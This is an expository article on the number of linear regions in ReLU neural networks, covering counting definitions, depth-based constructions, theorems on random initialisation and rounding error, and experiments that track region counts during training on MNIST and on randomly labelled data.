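# Does Gradient Descent Keep Neural Networks Simple? Linear Pieces in ReLU Networks During Training

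## What the pieces of a ReLU network are and how they are counted

A ReLU network is a neural network whose neurons use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies the ReLU to the result. The neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a final weighted sum gives the output. The weighted sums are linear and the ReLU has two linear pieces, so the network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at bends.

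The largest possible number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers, but trained networks have far fewer. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), on ReLU networks embedded in optimisation problems, reports that trained networks typically stay below the known bounds. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) add that the number of pieces depends strongly on the initial weights, the training method and the data. The question is how far gradient descent, the standard training method, is responsible for the low counts, which have several separate causes that hold under different conditions.

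### Kinks in the simplest network

Take one input x and a single layer of m neurons between input and output (a hidden layer):

f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + vₘ max(0, wₘx + bₘ)

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the input weight and bias of neuron j, and vⱼ is its output weight. Neuron j switches between off (output zero) and on at x = −bⱼ/wⱼ, where wⱼx + bⱼ = 0. The slope of f changes by vⱼ|wⱼ| at this point, which is called a kink, or in some papers a knot or breakpoint. Between neighbouring kinks f is a straight line.

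Three neurons are enough to make a bump:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

The kinks lie at 0, 1 and 2. Left of 0 every neuron is off and f is zero. From 0 to 1 the slope is 1, from 1 to 2 it is −1, and beyond 2 it is zero again, so f has three kinks and four pieces. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) state in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* that a network with one input always has one more piece than it has kinks, and that each neuron of the first layer contributes exactly one kink.

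So m neurons in one hidden layer give at most m + 1 pieces. With weights drawn at random they give exactly m + 1, because only an exact coincidence removes a kink, such as a weight of zero or two neurons that switch at the same point with slope changes that cancel. Over the whole line, training can therefore lower a shallow network's count only by moving kinks to the same point or driving weights to zero. Over the interval that holds the data, it can also lower the count by pushing kinks out of the interval. The count depends on the interval chosen. For example, the bump above has four pieces on the whole line but two between 0.5 and 1.5.

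### Pieces and activation regions

With more inputs, the kinks become lines, planes or, in general, hyperplanes (flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the input space), and two ways of dividing the input space can give different results. A piece, which most papers call a linear region, is a connected part of input space on which the network computes one linear function. An activation region is a part of input space on which the same neurons are on. No neuron switches inside an activation region, so the function is linear there, but neighbouring activation regions may have the same linear function and so belong to one piece.

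For example, in max(0, x) − max(0, −x), one neuron is on for positive x and the other for negative x, which makes two activation regions, but the function is just x, a single piece. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example of a two-input network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). The function has three pieces, with outputs 0, −x and −y. The network has five activation regions with non-zero area, three of which compute −y, or seven regions counting two that are only half-lines.

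The same researchers found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) counts pieces in the sense above, while *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) counts patterns of active neurons. The difference often matters little. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that there are always at least as many activation regions as pieces, and that for generic weights most activation regions carry different linear functions. But training can produce weights that are far from generic. For example, if all the neurons of one layer are off across a stretch of input space, many activation regions there merge into one piece.

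Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means, roughly, that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Experimenters therefore count something smaller. Some count along a straight segment through input space, which is easy. Qi and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with the whole segment and goes through the network layer by layer, cutting each current interval wherever a neuron in that layer switches. Because the procedure never merges intervals, it strictly counts activation regions along the segment. Others count within a two-dimensional slice, or in networks small enough for exhaustive search. Serra and colleagues took every way of splitting 22 neurons between two hidden layers, trained ten networks for each on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits,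 and counted all the regions by integer programming.

All counting methods weight a sharp bend and a barely visible one equally. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* cites earlier work in which many neighbouring pieces of trained networks had nearly the same linear function.

### The count for one hidden layer

In a network with a single hidden layer, each neuron's switching boundary is a hyperplane, and the activation regions are the cells that these hyperplanes cut out. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines in a plane. If we add the lines one at a time, line k crosses the k − 1 earlier lines at k − 1 points, which divide it into k stretches. Each stretch splits one existing cell in two, so line k adds k cells. The total for m lines is therefore 1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) = 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2.

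For m neurons and n inputs the general formula, due to Zaslavsky (1975), is a sum of binomial coefficients:

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is "m choose i", the number of ways to pick i things out of m. The formula gives the exact number of cells when the hyperplanes are in general position (in the plane: no two lines parallel, no three through one point) and an upper limit otherwise. Random weights and biases put them in general position. For 96 neurons and two inputs the sum is 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657. When there are many more neurons than inputs, the last term dominates and the sum is close to mⁿ/n!, here 96²/2 = 4,608. When there are no more neurons than inputs, the sum is 2ᵐ: every combination of on and off occurs somewhere.

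### How depth multiplies pieces

The inputs to a second-layer neuron are functions of x that already bend, so its switching boundary is also bent and can cross a straight line many times. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) used this geometry to prove that, in an asymptotic regime, deep networks can have many more pieces than shallow ones with the same number of neurons.

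The cleanest construction is a sawtooth. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, starts from the tent map, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Three ReLUs build it:

max(0, 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½))

Suppose the output of this tent is fed into a second copy. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first copy's output goes from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first copy's output returns from 1 to 0, and the second copy traces the tent again in reverse. Two copies make two teeth, three make four, and each further copy doubles the number. More generally, Telgarsky proves that the sum of two one-input functions with k and l pieces, which corresponds to adding width, has at most k + l pieces, while their composition, which corresponds to adding depth, can have as many as kl.

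A sawtooth with 2ᵏ teeth takes 3k + 4 neurons, according to Hanin and Rolnick (2019) in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. For k = 10, that is 34 neurons for 1,024 teeth, whereas a single hidden layer would need more than 2,000 because it needs one for every kink. Telgarsky makes a similar comparison using the task of classifying 2ᵏ points on a line whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network with two neurons in each of 2k layers classifies every point correctly, while a network with a fixed number of layers misclassifies at least a sixth of them unless its width grows exponentially with k.

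Montúfar and colleagues describe the general mechanism as folding. Each layer can map several parts of its input space onto the same region, so whatever the later layers compute on that region is repeated in each part. For one input, Serra and colleagues show that the maximum number of pieces is exactly the product of (width + 1) over all layers, provided that every layer has at least three neurons. Three layers of 32 neurons can thus reach 33³ = 35,937 pieces, while one layer of 96 can reach at most 97. For two inputs, their lower bound shows that three layers of 32 can reach more than 44 million pieces, while one layer of 96 can reach at most 4,657. No ReLU network with N neurons can have more than 2ᴺ pieces, because its neurons have at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns.

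However, the advantage of depth depends on a small input dimension. Serra and colleagues also prove that when there are at least as many inputs as neurons in total, a single layer can produce more regions than the same neurons split evenly over several layers. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so this result covers MNIST networks with up to 784 neurons.

### Why the sawtooth is fragile

The maximum counts depend on precisely matched weights. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima, 2025) gives the weights for the folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues. Every layer except the last uses weights of size p and 2p, where p is the number of folds per layer, and from the second layer on their signs alternate in a fixed order. Random weights have no such pattern, and in random networks the average number of pieces along a line is only about proportional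 to the number of neurons.

Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of the sawtooth network, and most of the teeth disappeared. To see why, suppose that each copy of the tent map peaks at ½ instead of 1. The first copy's output never exceeds ½, so the second copy uses only its rising side and nothing folds. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) gives the same argument for tents shrunk to a sixth of their height or less, where composing any number of them produces one smaller tent. A peak only slightly below 1 does less harm at first, but the tent has slope 2, so each later copy doubles the error.

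This is compatible with the theorem of Montúfar and colleagues that any network with finitely many pieces keeps at least that many under small enough changes to its weights. The theorem guarantees that some safe distance exists but doesn't give its size, and for a sawtooth with 1,024 teeth the distance is far below 0.1. Because the distance is always greater than zero, networks with very many pieces fill a region of non-zero volume among all possible weights. A random draw can therefore land on one in principle, though Montúfar and colleagues allow that the probability "may be very small".

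None of this concerns training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that Telgarsky's result, for example, proves that a compact deep network exists but not that training will find it.

### Gradient descent and what it can choose between

Training starts from random weights and biases, written together as θ, and adjusts them to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the training examples. A common choice is the sum of squared differences between the network's outputs and the target values. Gradient descent repeats one step:

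θ ← θ − η ∇loss(θ)

where ∇loss is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. As η shrinks towards zero, the sequence of steps approaches a smooth path that obeys dθ/dt = −∇loss(θ). This limit is gradient flow. Theorists often prove results for gradient flow first, because a differential equation is easier to handle than a sequence of jumps, and then ask what finite steps change.

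In the one-input network, changing vⱼ alters how sharply f bends at kink j but does not move the kink. Changing wⱼ or bⱼ moves the kink, unless the two change in proportion. If neuron j is off at every training example, the gradient with respect to all three is zero, so gradient descent on the loss alone leaves that kink in place.

A network interpolates the data if it fits every training example exactly, and usually many different networks do. Suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the targets 0, 1 and 2. The line f(x) = x fits them with one piece. The same line with a thousand teeth added between 0 and 1 also fits them, provided that the teeth vanish at the three inputs. Both have zero training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. Which solution training reaches depends on the starting weights and the training method. A method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others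 that fit equally well is its implicit bias, which is unrelated to the bias bⱼ of a neuron. Implicit bias is one way gradient descent could keep networks simple. A weaker possibility is that the random starting network already has few pieces and gradient descent does not add many.

### Simple compared with what?

The literature uses three standards to judge whether a network has few pieces. Suppose that the training data lie on a straight line, and that two networks, each with one input and 96 neurons, both end training with 97 pieces.

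| | One layer of 96 | Three layers of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces after training | 97 | 97 |
| Share of the maximum | 100% | 0.27% |
| Pieces per neuron | about 1 | about 1 |
| Pieces that the data require | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the number of pieces by the maximum makes the deep network look extremely simple and the shallow one as complex as possible, even though both have the same number of pieces. This ratio mostly reflects how fast the maximum grows with depth. The number of pieces per neuron is steadier and can be used to compare networks of different shapes. Qi and colleagues define both ratios for pieces counted along lines.

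The third standard for judging the number of pieces is how many the data require. Kogan and colleagues divide the expected number of pieces in a network by the smallest number that a piecewise linear function needs to match a given target function within a fixed tolerance. This ratio can be computed only if the target function is known. When only training examples are available, the natural comparison is the smallest number of pieces that fits them. For N examples with a single input variable and distinct input values, that number is at most N − 1, because straight segments between neighboring points fit them all. Both networks in the table have 97 pieces where one would be enough. Showing that a deep network has about one piece per neuron therefore does not show that it has only as many pieces as its data require.

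## Why randomly placed biases produce few pieces

The first possible cause of the low counts is the random biases that training starts from, which are set before gradient descent begins. A random bias seldom lands where it would make its neuron switch on and off many times. Hanin and Rolnick proved versions of this in 2019, first for pieces along a line, in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, and then for any number of inputs, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

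### How often a neuron crosses its bias

In a ReLU network with one input x, let z(x) be the weighted sum that a neuron in any layer receives, without the bias. The neuron outputs max(0, z(x) − b), where −b is the bias. It switches on or off wherever the graph of z crosses the horizontal line at height b. The network can bend only where some neuron switches, so on an interval I it has at most one more linear piece than the total number of crossings of all its neurons.

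For a neuron in the first layer, z is a straight line and crosses the level b once. In later layers z already has kinks and may cross the level many times. To find the average number, hold all the weights and all the other biases fixed, so that z is one particular zigzag, and let b be random with probability density ρ. As the input moves from x to x + dx, z moves through a range of values of length |z′(x)| dx. The probability that b lies in this range is ρ(z(x)) |z′(x)| dx. Adding up these probabilities over the interval gives

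expected crossings in I = ∫ |z′(x)| ρ(z(x)) dx

If z is never steeper than some constant C_grad, and the density ρ never exceeds some constant C_bias, then

expected crossings in I ≤ (length of I) × C_grad × C_bias

When the weights are random too, the average steepness at each input only needs to stay below C_grad. Hanin and Rolnick's exact formula has one more factor, which counts a crossing only if a chain of switched-on neurons connects the neuron to the output. Without such a chain, the kink does not reach the output. Dropping this factor can only raise the bound.

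Suppose, for example, that every z has slope at most 1, the biases are uniform on [−1, 1], so their density is ½, and the interval has length 2. Each neuron then adds at most 2 × 1 × ½ = 1 kink on average, so a network of 100 neurons has at most 101 pieces on average. A single layer of 100 neurons can never have more than 101 pieces. Ten layers of 10 neurons could have 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, but they also have at most 101 on average.

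A network can escape this limit with steep slopes, or with gentle slopes and a very well-placed bias. After k copies of the tent map, the sawtooth has slope 2ᵏ, so C_grad is itself exponential in the depth. As an example of the second way, suppose that z zigzags between 0 and 0.001 with slope ±1 over an interval of length 2. It then crosses every level in that band 2,000 times, but a bias drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] falls inside the band with probability 1/2,000, so the average is again one crossing. Hanin and Rolnick argue that a sensible random start produces neither steep nor finely coordinated slopes, and they expect gradient-based training to have difficulty learning either.

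The zigzag also illustrates a companion result, which the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses to explain the theorem. If the slope is at most 1, the interval has length c and the bias is uniform on a range of length δ, then the probability of at least t crossings is at most c/(δt). To cross every level in some set at least t times, a function must travel up and down at least t times the length of that set. With slope at most 1 it can travel no further than c, so the set has length at most c/t. In the zigzag example the bound is 2/(2 × 2,000), exactly the one chance in 2,000 found above. The same textbook shows two random networks of different depth, with 114 and 110 pieces, and remarks that the counts do not make clear which network is deeper.

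### The theorem for several inputs

For networks with more than one input, Hanin and Rolnick could bound only the total size of the boundaries between pieces in their first paper. With two inputs, this is the total length of the bends per unit area, which grows at most in proportion to the number of neurons. They conjectured a bound on the number of pieces and proved it in their second paper.

The theorem covers feed-forward networks with n inputs, one output and N neurons in which no two connections share a weight. This last requirement excludes convolutional networks, though Hanin and Rolnick believe that a similar result holds for them. The weights and biases must be random and satisfy four conditions:

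1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. Any group of biases still has a density once all the weights and all the other biases are known.
3. For some constant C_grad, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ᵐ is at most C_gradᵐ for every neuron, every input x and every m ≥ 1. Here ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the input, the many-input version of the slope.
4. For some constant C_bias, the density of any k biases, given all the weights and the other biases, is at most C_biasᵏ.

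Then there are a constant T and a minimum size, both depending only on C_grad and C_bias, such that in every cube above the minimum size

expected activation regions per unit volume ≤ (T × N)ⁿ / n!

provided that the network has at least as many neurons as inputs. Since a network never has more pieces than activation regions, the bound limits pieces too.

The proof bounds the number of regions by counting their corners. With two inputs, the regions inside a square are polygons, and each has at least one corner. Most corners are points where the boundaries of two neurons cross, and at most four regions meet at such a point. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, and the one-input calculation, applied to two neurons at once, gives each pair at most (C_grad × C_bias)² crossings per unit area on average. The bound therefore grows like N²/2. With n inputs, a corner is a point where n neurons switch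 together, at most 2ⁿ regions meet there, and the number of ways to choose n neurons is roughly Nⁿ/n!. The proof also adds a factor of up to 16 per input dimension, which is included in T.

If condition 3 must hold for every m, the gradient must stay below C_grad with certainty, which Gaussian weights do not satisfy. But the argument multiplies the gradients of at most n neurons, so the condition only needs to hold for m up to n. The condition on the number of neurons matters more in practice. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, such as an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 96 neurons, the theorem gives only the bound 2ᴺ, which holds for every ReLU network. The theorem is informative for such a network only along a line or within a plane through input space, where the number of inputs is effectively one or two, and this is where Hanin and Rolnick counted pieces.

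### Why depth drops out

A neuron with a randomly placed bias switches on or off about once along the whole line. It therefore cuts one existing piece in two, adding about one piece however many there already are. A layer multiplies the number of pieces, as the usual intuition suggests, only if its neurons switch inside most of the existing pieces, as they do in the sawtooth.

For this to work equally well in every layer, the slopes must not grow with depth. The standard random initialisation prevents such growth by giving each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, so that the components of ∇z have variance 2 in every layer. Hanin and Rolnick argue heuristically that a neuron in the tenth layer therefore adds as many regions on average as one in the first. If so, a deep random network has about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons,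 or Nⁿ/n! when N is much larger than n.

Depth can still weaken the result, because the known bound on C_grad grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the layers. Ten layers of 100 neurons give a sum of 0.1, while 100 layers of 10 neurons give a sum of 10 and a much weaker bound. Hanin and Rolnick point out that networks with a large sum are numerically unstable and hard to train anyway. They also suspect, but have not proved, that depth affects how much the number of regions varies. A single layer with random weights always has the same number of regions, whereas the number in deeper networks varies from one random draw to the next.

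Random biases also keep the count from being very low. For the standard initialisation, Hanin and Rolnick prove a lower bound also proportional to the number of neurons. When they counted regions along lines through the origin and an MNIST image, their untrained networks had very nearly one region per neuron. Random biases can therefore explain counts near the number of neurons, but not lower ones.

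### What the distribution of the biases does

C_bias is the maximum of the bias density, so the bound is tighter when the biases are widely spread than when they are crowded around one value. But the bound concerns the number of regions per unit of input space, and the total over the whole space behaves differently.

Multiplying every bias in a ReLU network by the same positive number c does not change the number of linear regions. If we multiply the input by c as well, each first-layer neuron receives c times its former value, so it is on exactly when it was on before and its output is c times as large. The same then holds for every later layer. The new network therefore has the same pattern of regions as the old one, scaled by a factor of c. When c is less than 1, the pattern shrinks towards the origin.

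Scaling the weights is less simple, because multiplying all of them by c has the same effect on the regions as dividing the biases of layer k by cᵏ, a different factor for each layer. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that the total number of regions stays approximately the same, and the untrained networks they tested with different weight scales all had similar counts.

Kogan and colleagues work out where the kinks lie in a very wide random network with one input. They cut the line into tiny intervals and compute the probability that z − b has opposite signs at the two ends of each. If the biases have standard deviation σ, a neuron in layer k has on average

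(1/π) × [arctan(√2 B / (√k σ)) − arctan(√2 A / (√k σ))]

crossings between A and B. Over the whole line the two arctangents differ by π, so the average is exactly one crossing per neuron, whatever σ and k are. Almost all of these crossings survive to the output. Each neuron of the next layer passes a kink on with probability ½, so the chance that none of them does so halves with every added neuron. The expected number of kinks divided by the number of neurons therefore tends to 1 as the layers widen. Half of the crossings of a layer-k neuron lie, on average, within σ√(k/2) of zero.

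Hanin and Rolnick used biases with variance 10⁻⁶ in their experiments, so σ = 0.001 and the peak density is 1/(0.001 × √(2π)), or about 400. With slopes of about 1 and an interval from −1 to 1, the bound allows nearly 800 kinks per neuron, or about 80,000 for 100 neurons. The exact integral above gives just under one per neuron. The bound is much larger because it replaces ρ(z(x)) with its peak value along the whole interval, but the density is near 400 only when z(x) is within about 0.001 of zero, which happens on only a tiny part of the interval. The experiments found about one region per neuron, which agrees with the exact integral but doesn't test the bound, because the bound would hold even with hundreds of times as many regions.

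If all biases are exactly zero, their density has no finite peak, so C_bias is infinite and the theorem does not apply, but the network can still have very few pieces. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. With one input, the function is therefore a straight line on each side of zero, and its two pieces at most are too few to fit most data. With more inputs, every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Hanin and Rolnick prove that setting all the biases of a network to zero never increases its total number of regions, and they estimate informally that the total then grows like n × Nⁿ⁻¹ instead of Nⁿ.

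### From random weights to trained weights

The four conditions are not specific to the start of training, and they allow any joint distribution of weights and biases, including strongly correlated ones. If we draw a random start and train for 1,000 steps, the resulting weights and biases are still random, so the theorem covers them as long as the conditions hold with some constants. In the first version of their first paper, Hanin and Rolnick wrote that the main result "holds throughout training". They weakened this claim in the revised version, writing that low counts after training are "strongly suggested" by the theorem, "though not a direct consequence of it".

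The gap is in the constants, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that there is "no a priori reason" for them to stay bounded. C_grad can grow if the network learns a steep function, and the bound rises in proportion to C_grad for one input and to its nth power for n inputs. Hanin and Rolnick believe, without having checked all the details, that C_grad stays bounded in very wide networks whose weights barely move. C_bias is harder to control because it measures how uncertain a bias remains once all the weights and other biases are known. Suppose training moved each kink of a one-layer network onto a training input. Given a neuron's weight, its bias could then take only a few values, so it would no longer have a density and the theorem would not apply. The network would still have fewer pieces than before because many kinks would coincide, so failing the theorem's conditions does not imply that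 the number of pieces has increased.

The guarantee also bounds only the average over random starts. By Markov's inequality, at most half of the training runs can end with more than twice as many pieces as the bound, but the theorem gives no limit for any particular run or for a network that starts from specially chosen weights.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, avoid the problem with C_bias by keeping the trained weights and adding independent Gaussian noise to each bias after training. The density of bends around an input x is then approximately a sum over neurons of ‖∇z(x)‖ times the density of the noisy bias at z(x), as in Hanin and Rolnick's formula. They average this density over the data and call the result local complexity. Because the experimenter fixes the noise level σ, the peak density 1/(σ√(2π)) is the same at every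 stage of training, so an upper bound depends only on the gradients, and through them on the size of the weights. However, local complexity describes the average over many networks close to the trained one, not the trained network's own count. How it changes during training remains, in their words, "an open problem".

### Rounding errors as a source of randomness

Gradient descent in exact arithmetic has no randomness after initialisation, but computers make rounding errors. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (Karner, Kazeev and Petersen, 2023) uses these errors in place of random initial biases. Each training step introduces new errors, so the argument does not depend on how much randomness remains from initialisation.

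In their model, u is the exact gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's bias b. One step of training then gives

new b = b − η (1 + εθ) u

where η is the step size, ε is the relative size of the rounding error and θ is a random number, uniform between −½ and ½ and independent for each neuron. The weights receive independent errors of the same kind. The new bias is thus uniform on an interval of length ηε|u|, and its density is 1/(ηε|u|). If the slopes are at most 1, the crossing integral gives the neuron at most ℓ/(ηε|u|) crossings on average along a line of length ℓ. Karner and colleagues use the c/(δt) bound instead, which adds a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of neurons.

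They make two assumptions. The first is that few bias gradients are tiny without being zero: the sum of 1/|u| over all neurons with non-zero u must be at most c₀ × N^ν, for constants c₀ and ν. A neuron with u = 0 must be off for all inputs, so that it adds no kinks. The second assumption is that the slope of every z with respect to the input is at most 1, or at most some other fixed number. For a line of length ℓ and a network of L layers, the expected number of pieces after one step is then at most

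1 + 2 c₀ ℓ L N^ν ln N / (η ε)

This bound is polynomial in the number of neurons and nearly linear in the number of layers. At any given step of training, the count exceeds twice the bound with probability at most ½. Each step has fresh rounding errors, so if the assumptions hold at every step, the chance of exceeding twice the bound ten times in a row is less than one in 1,000. The bound weakens towards the end of training as the gradients shrink. For the squared loss, Karner and colleagues estimate that c₀/η grows no faster than the number of steps to the power 3/2, so an exponential number of pieces would need an exponential number of steps.

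The second assumption is nearly the same as the condition on C_grad, so the result replaces only one of the two constants that training might worsen. Karner and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that common initialisations satisfy it and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours gentle slopes. They tested the first assumption numerically by computing the bias gradients of random networks fitted to 500 points on a sine curve. The networks had three to seven layers, with 100 to 400 neurons per layer. With ν = 2, c₀ was below 0.1 in about half of the cases. The test covers only the first step of training, when the gradients are still large.

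### How much the rounding bound rules out

The bound has the rounding error ε in its denominator, so it is weaker when the arithmetic is more accurate. In single precision (32-bit), one operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The error in a gradient can be much larger, because computing it takes many operations. As an extreme case, Karner and colleagues construct a network with eight layers of 65 neurons and non-zero weights of size 1 to 10. It should return its input unchanged, but in double precision it returns zero, because it adds a huge number to the input and then subtracts it. They also compared single- and double-precision gradients of ordinary random networks over 10,000 runs. The typical error was larger in deeper networks. It was up to five orders of magnitude above the limit for one operation, which puts ε at roughly 10⁻³ in the worst cases.

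For a network with four hidden layers of 50 neurons, a line of length 1, a step size of 0.02 and the measured values c₀ = 0.1 and ν = 2, the bound is about 10⁷/ε pieces. That is about 2 × 10¹⁴ pieces for ε = 6 × 10⁻⁸ and about 10¹⁰ for ε = 10⁻³. But a network of this shape with one input can have at most 51⁴ pieces, or about 6.8 million. With seven hidden layers the maximum is about 9 × 10¹¹, and the bound is below it only for the larger error, where it is still about 6 × 10¹⁰. The theorem shows that the count cannot keep growing exponentially as layers are added, but it excludes almost nothing for networks of moderate depth.

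The experiments are consistent with this. Karner and colleagues trained networks with 50 neurons per layer to reproduce 1 − x²/2 and cos x on the interval from 0 to 1. During training they added relative noise between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ to every matrix–vector multiplication. The number of activation regions stayed far below the bound and did not clearly depend on the noise level. They conclude that numerical error is one obstacle to large numbers of pieces and that there may be many others. They add that when the count is this low, noise in the biases could even create new pieces.

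To make the effect visible, the experiment had to start from a network that already had many pieces. It used a known construction with four neurons per layer that approximates x² and has 2ᴸ⁻¹ pieces for L layers, which is 2,048 for 12 layers and 8,192 for 14. The target function was 0.99999x², so the network was almost correct before training. Over 200 steps, the networks with the noisiest arithmetic lost activation regions fastest. Those with the most accurate arithmetic kept many more, and some gained regions. Even the smallest noise tested, 5 × 10⁻⁵ per multiplication, was nearly 1,000 times the single-precision limit. The fitting error barely changed in any run, so the loss did little to favor either keeping or removing the extra pieces.

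## How the number of pieces changes during training

Random biases explain why a ReLU network starts training with few pieces. The count during training has to be measured, because the constants in the theorem can grow as the weights change. In most experiments, the total stays within a small factor of its starting value. But the pieces also move, so the number near the training data can change differently from the number along a whole line or plane.

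### Exact counts in a plane

Hanin and Rolnick count the activation regions in a plane by adding neurons one at a time, from the first hidden layer to the last. They start with one region, such as a square, and keep a list of regions with the linear functions that the neurons compute on each. On any region in the list, the next neuron's weighted sum plus bias is linear. A linear function on a polygon takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so the signs at the corners show whether the neuron switches on or off inside the region. If the signs differ, the neuron's boundary cuts the region in two, and the two parts replace it in the list. Otherwise, the region stays whole.

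Suppose the next neuron has the values 3, 1, −1 and 1 at the corners of a square, going around it. Its boundary cuts off the corner with the value −1, leaving a triangle where the neuron is off and a pentagon where it is on. The procedure is the same along a line, with the two ends of an interval in place of the corners.

This method finds every region, however small, while a grid of sample points misses regions that lie between the points. It needs more computation as the number of regions grows, so it is practical only because the counts are low. It also works in three or more dimensions, but it slows down quickly there because the counts are much higher.

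### Estimates near a data point

For networks with many inputs and many layers, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate how densely the boundaries lie around a given input x:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to each other and move from x a short distance r both ways along each. This gives 50 points that outline a small neighbourhood of x. The usual r is 0.005.
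2. Compute the first layer's weighted sums at all 50 points. If a neuron is on at some points and off at others, its boundary crosses the neighbourhood.
3. Pass the 50 points through the layer and repeat the test in the next layer, then add up the crossings.

The result is a number of boundaries, which doesn't determine the number of pieces. Ten boundaries can cut a 25-dimensional neighbourhood into as few as 11 pieces, if they never meet inside it, or as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The estimate also becomes less reliable in later layers, because each layer distorts the neighbourhood and the 50 points outline it less well. In a convolutional network, the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large r but stayed low for r up to 0.014. Humayun and colleagues compared the estimate with exact counts in a network with three layers of 200 neurons, around 500 training images at 20 moments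 in training. The estimate and the exact counts rose and fell in the same pattern.

They call their estimate local complexity. Patel and Montúfar use the same name for a different quantity, the average density of bends when noise is added to the biases.

Hanin and Rolnick also measure the distance from an input x to the nearest boundary:

distance = the smallest value, over all neurons, of |z(x) − b| / ‖∇z(x)‖

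Here z(x) − b is how far the neuron is from switching, and ‖∇z(x)‖ is the fastest rate at which z can change as the input moves. The formula is exact even though z is only piecewise linear. A neuron's boundary can be somewhere other than where the formula gives only if another neuron's boundary comes first, and then that other neuron gives the minimum.

### The dip and recovery on MNIST

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of various widths to classify MNIST digits. They trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. All the networks reached 95–98% accuracy on test images. In each of five runs, they counted regions along 100 lines, each passing through the origin and a randomly chosen training image.

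Every network started with very nearly one region per neuron, as the theory of random biases suggests. The count fell slightly early in training and then rose again, staying close to the number of neurons throughout. Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in planes through the origin and two training images, averaging over ten runs with five planes each. These counts started near N²/2 for N neurons (1,800 for three layers of 20), then also dipped and recovered.

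The distance to the nearest boundary changed in the opposite direction. Averaged over 10,000 random inputs with the same pixel statistics as MNIST, it first grew quickly and then shrank more slowly. It stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, or about 0.002 to 0.008 for three layers of 64 neurons.

A rough calculation reproduces the lower figure. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MNIST image lies about 9.4 from the origin, and its component along a random direction in 784 dimensions is typically 9.4/√784, or about 0.33. With biases close to zero, this is the typical distance from the image to one neuron's boundary. The smallest of N such distances averages about 1.25 × 0.33/N, or 0.42/N. The starting distance therefore follows from the geometry of random directions, and training raised it at most about fourfold.

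Because of the same near-zero biases, the number of pieces along a whole line is a poor measure of the number near the data. In an untrained network, half of the first-layer kinks on a line through the origin lie within about 0.02 of the origin, far from any image. Training could move many of them out to where the images are without changing the total.

Distances also varied widely around the average, spanning many orders of magnitude in a network with four layers of 16 neurons. Their distribution shifted only slightly towards larger values during training. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that the growth and later shrinking of regions may reflect two phases of learning, in which a network first picks up simple patterns and then fits individual examples.

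### Memorising random labels

MNIST is an easy task, and a network might add many more pieces on a harder one. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. In one experiment, they replaced a varying share of the MNIST labels with random ones and trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons. The number of pieces along a line stayed near 96, the number of neurons, and was slightly higher when more of the labels were random.

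In another experiment, the same network learned random yes/no labels for random points in the plane, in 40 runs of 2,000 epochs each. It started with about 4,608 regions. The count rose during training, and it rose more when there were more points to memorise, until there were so many that training failed. With 5,000 points, no learning rate (step size) produced more than a small multiple of the starting count. The highest count came at a learning rate of 0.001, and at 0.01 the network failed to learn.

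The size of the initial weights made little difference to the number of regions during training either. Networks with larger initial weights did have more regions at the same accuracy, but poorly scaled weights made high accuracy harder to reach.

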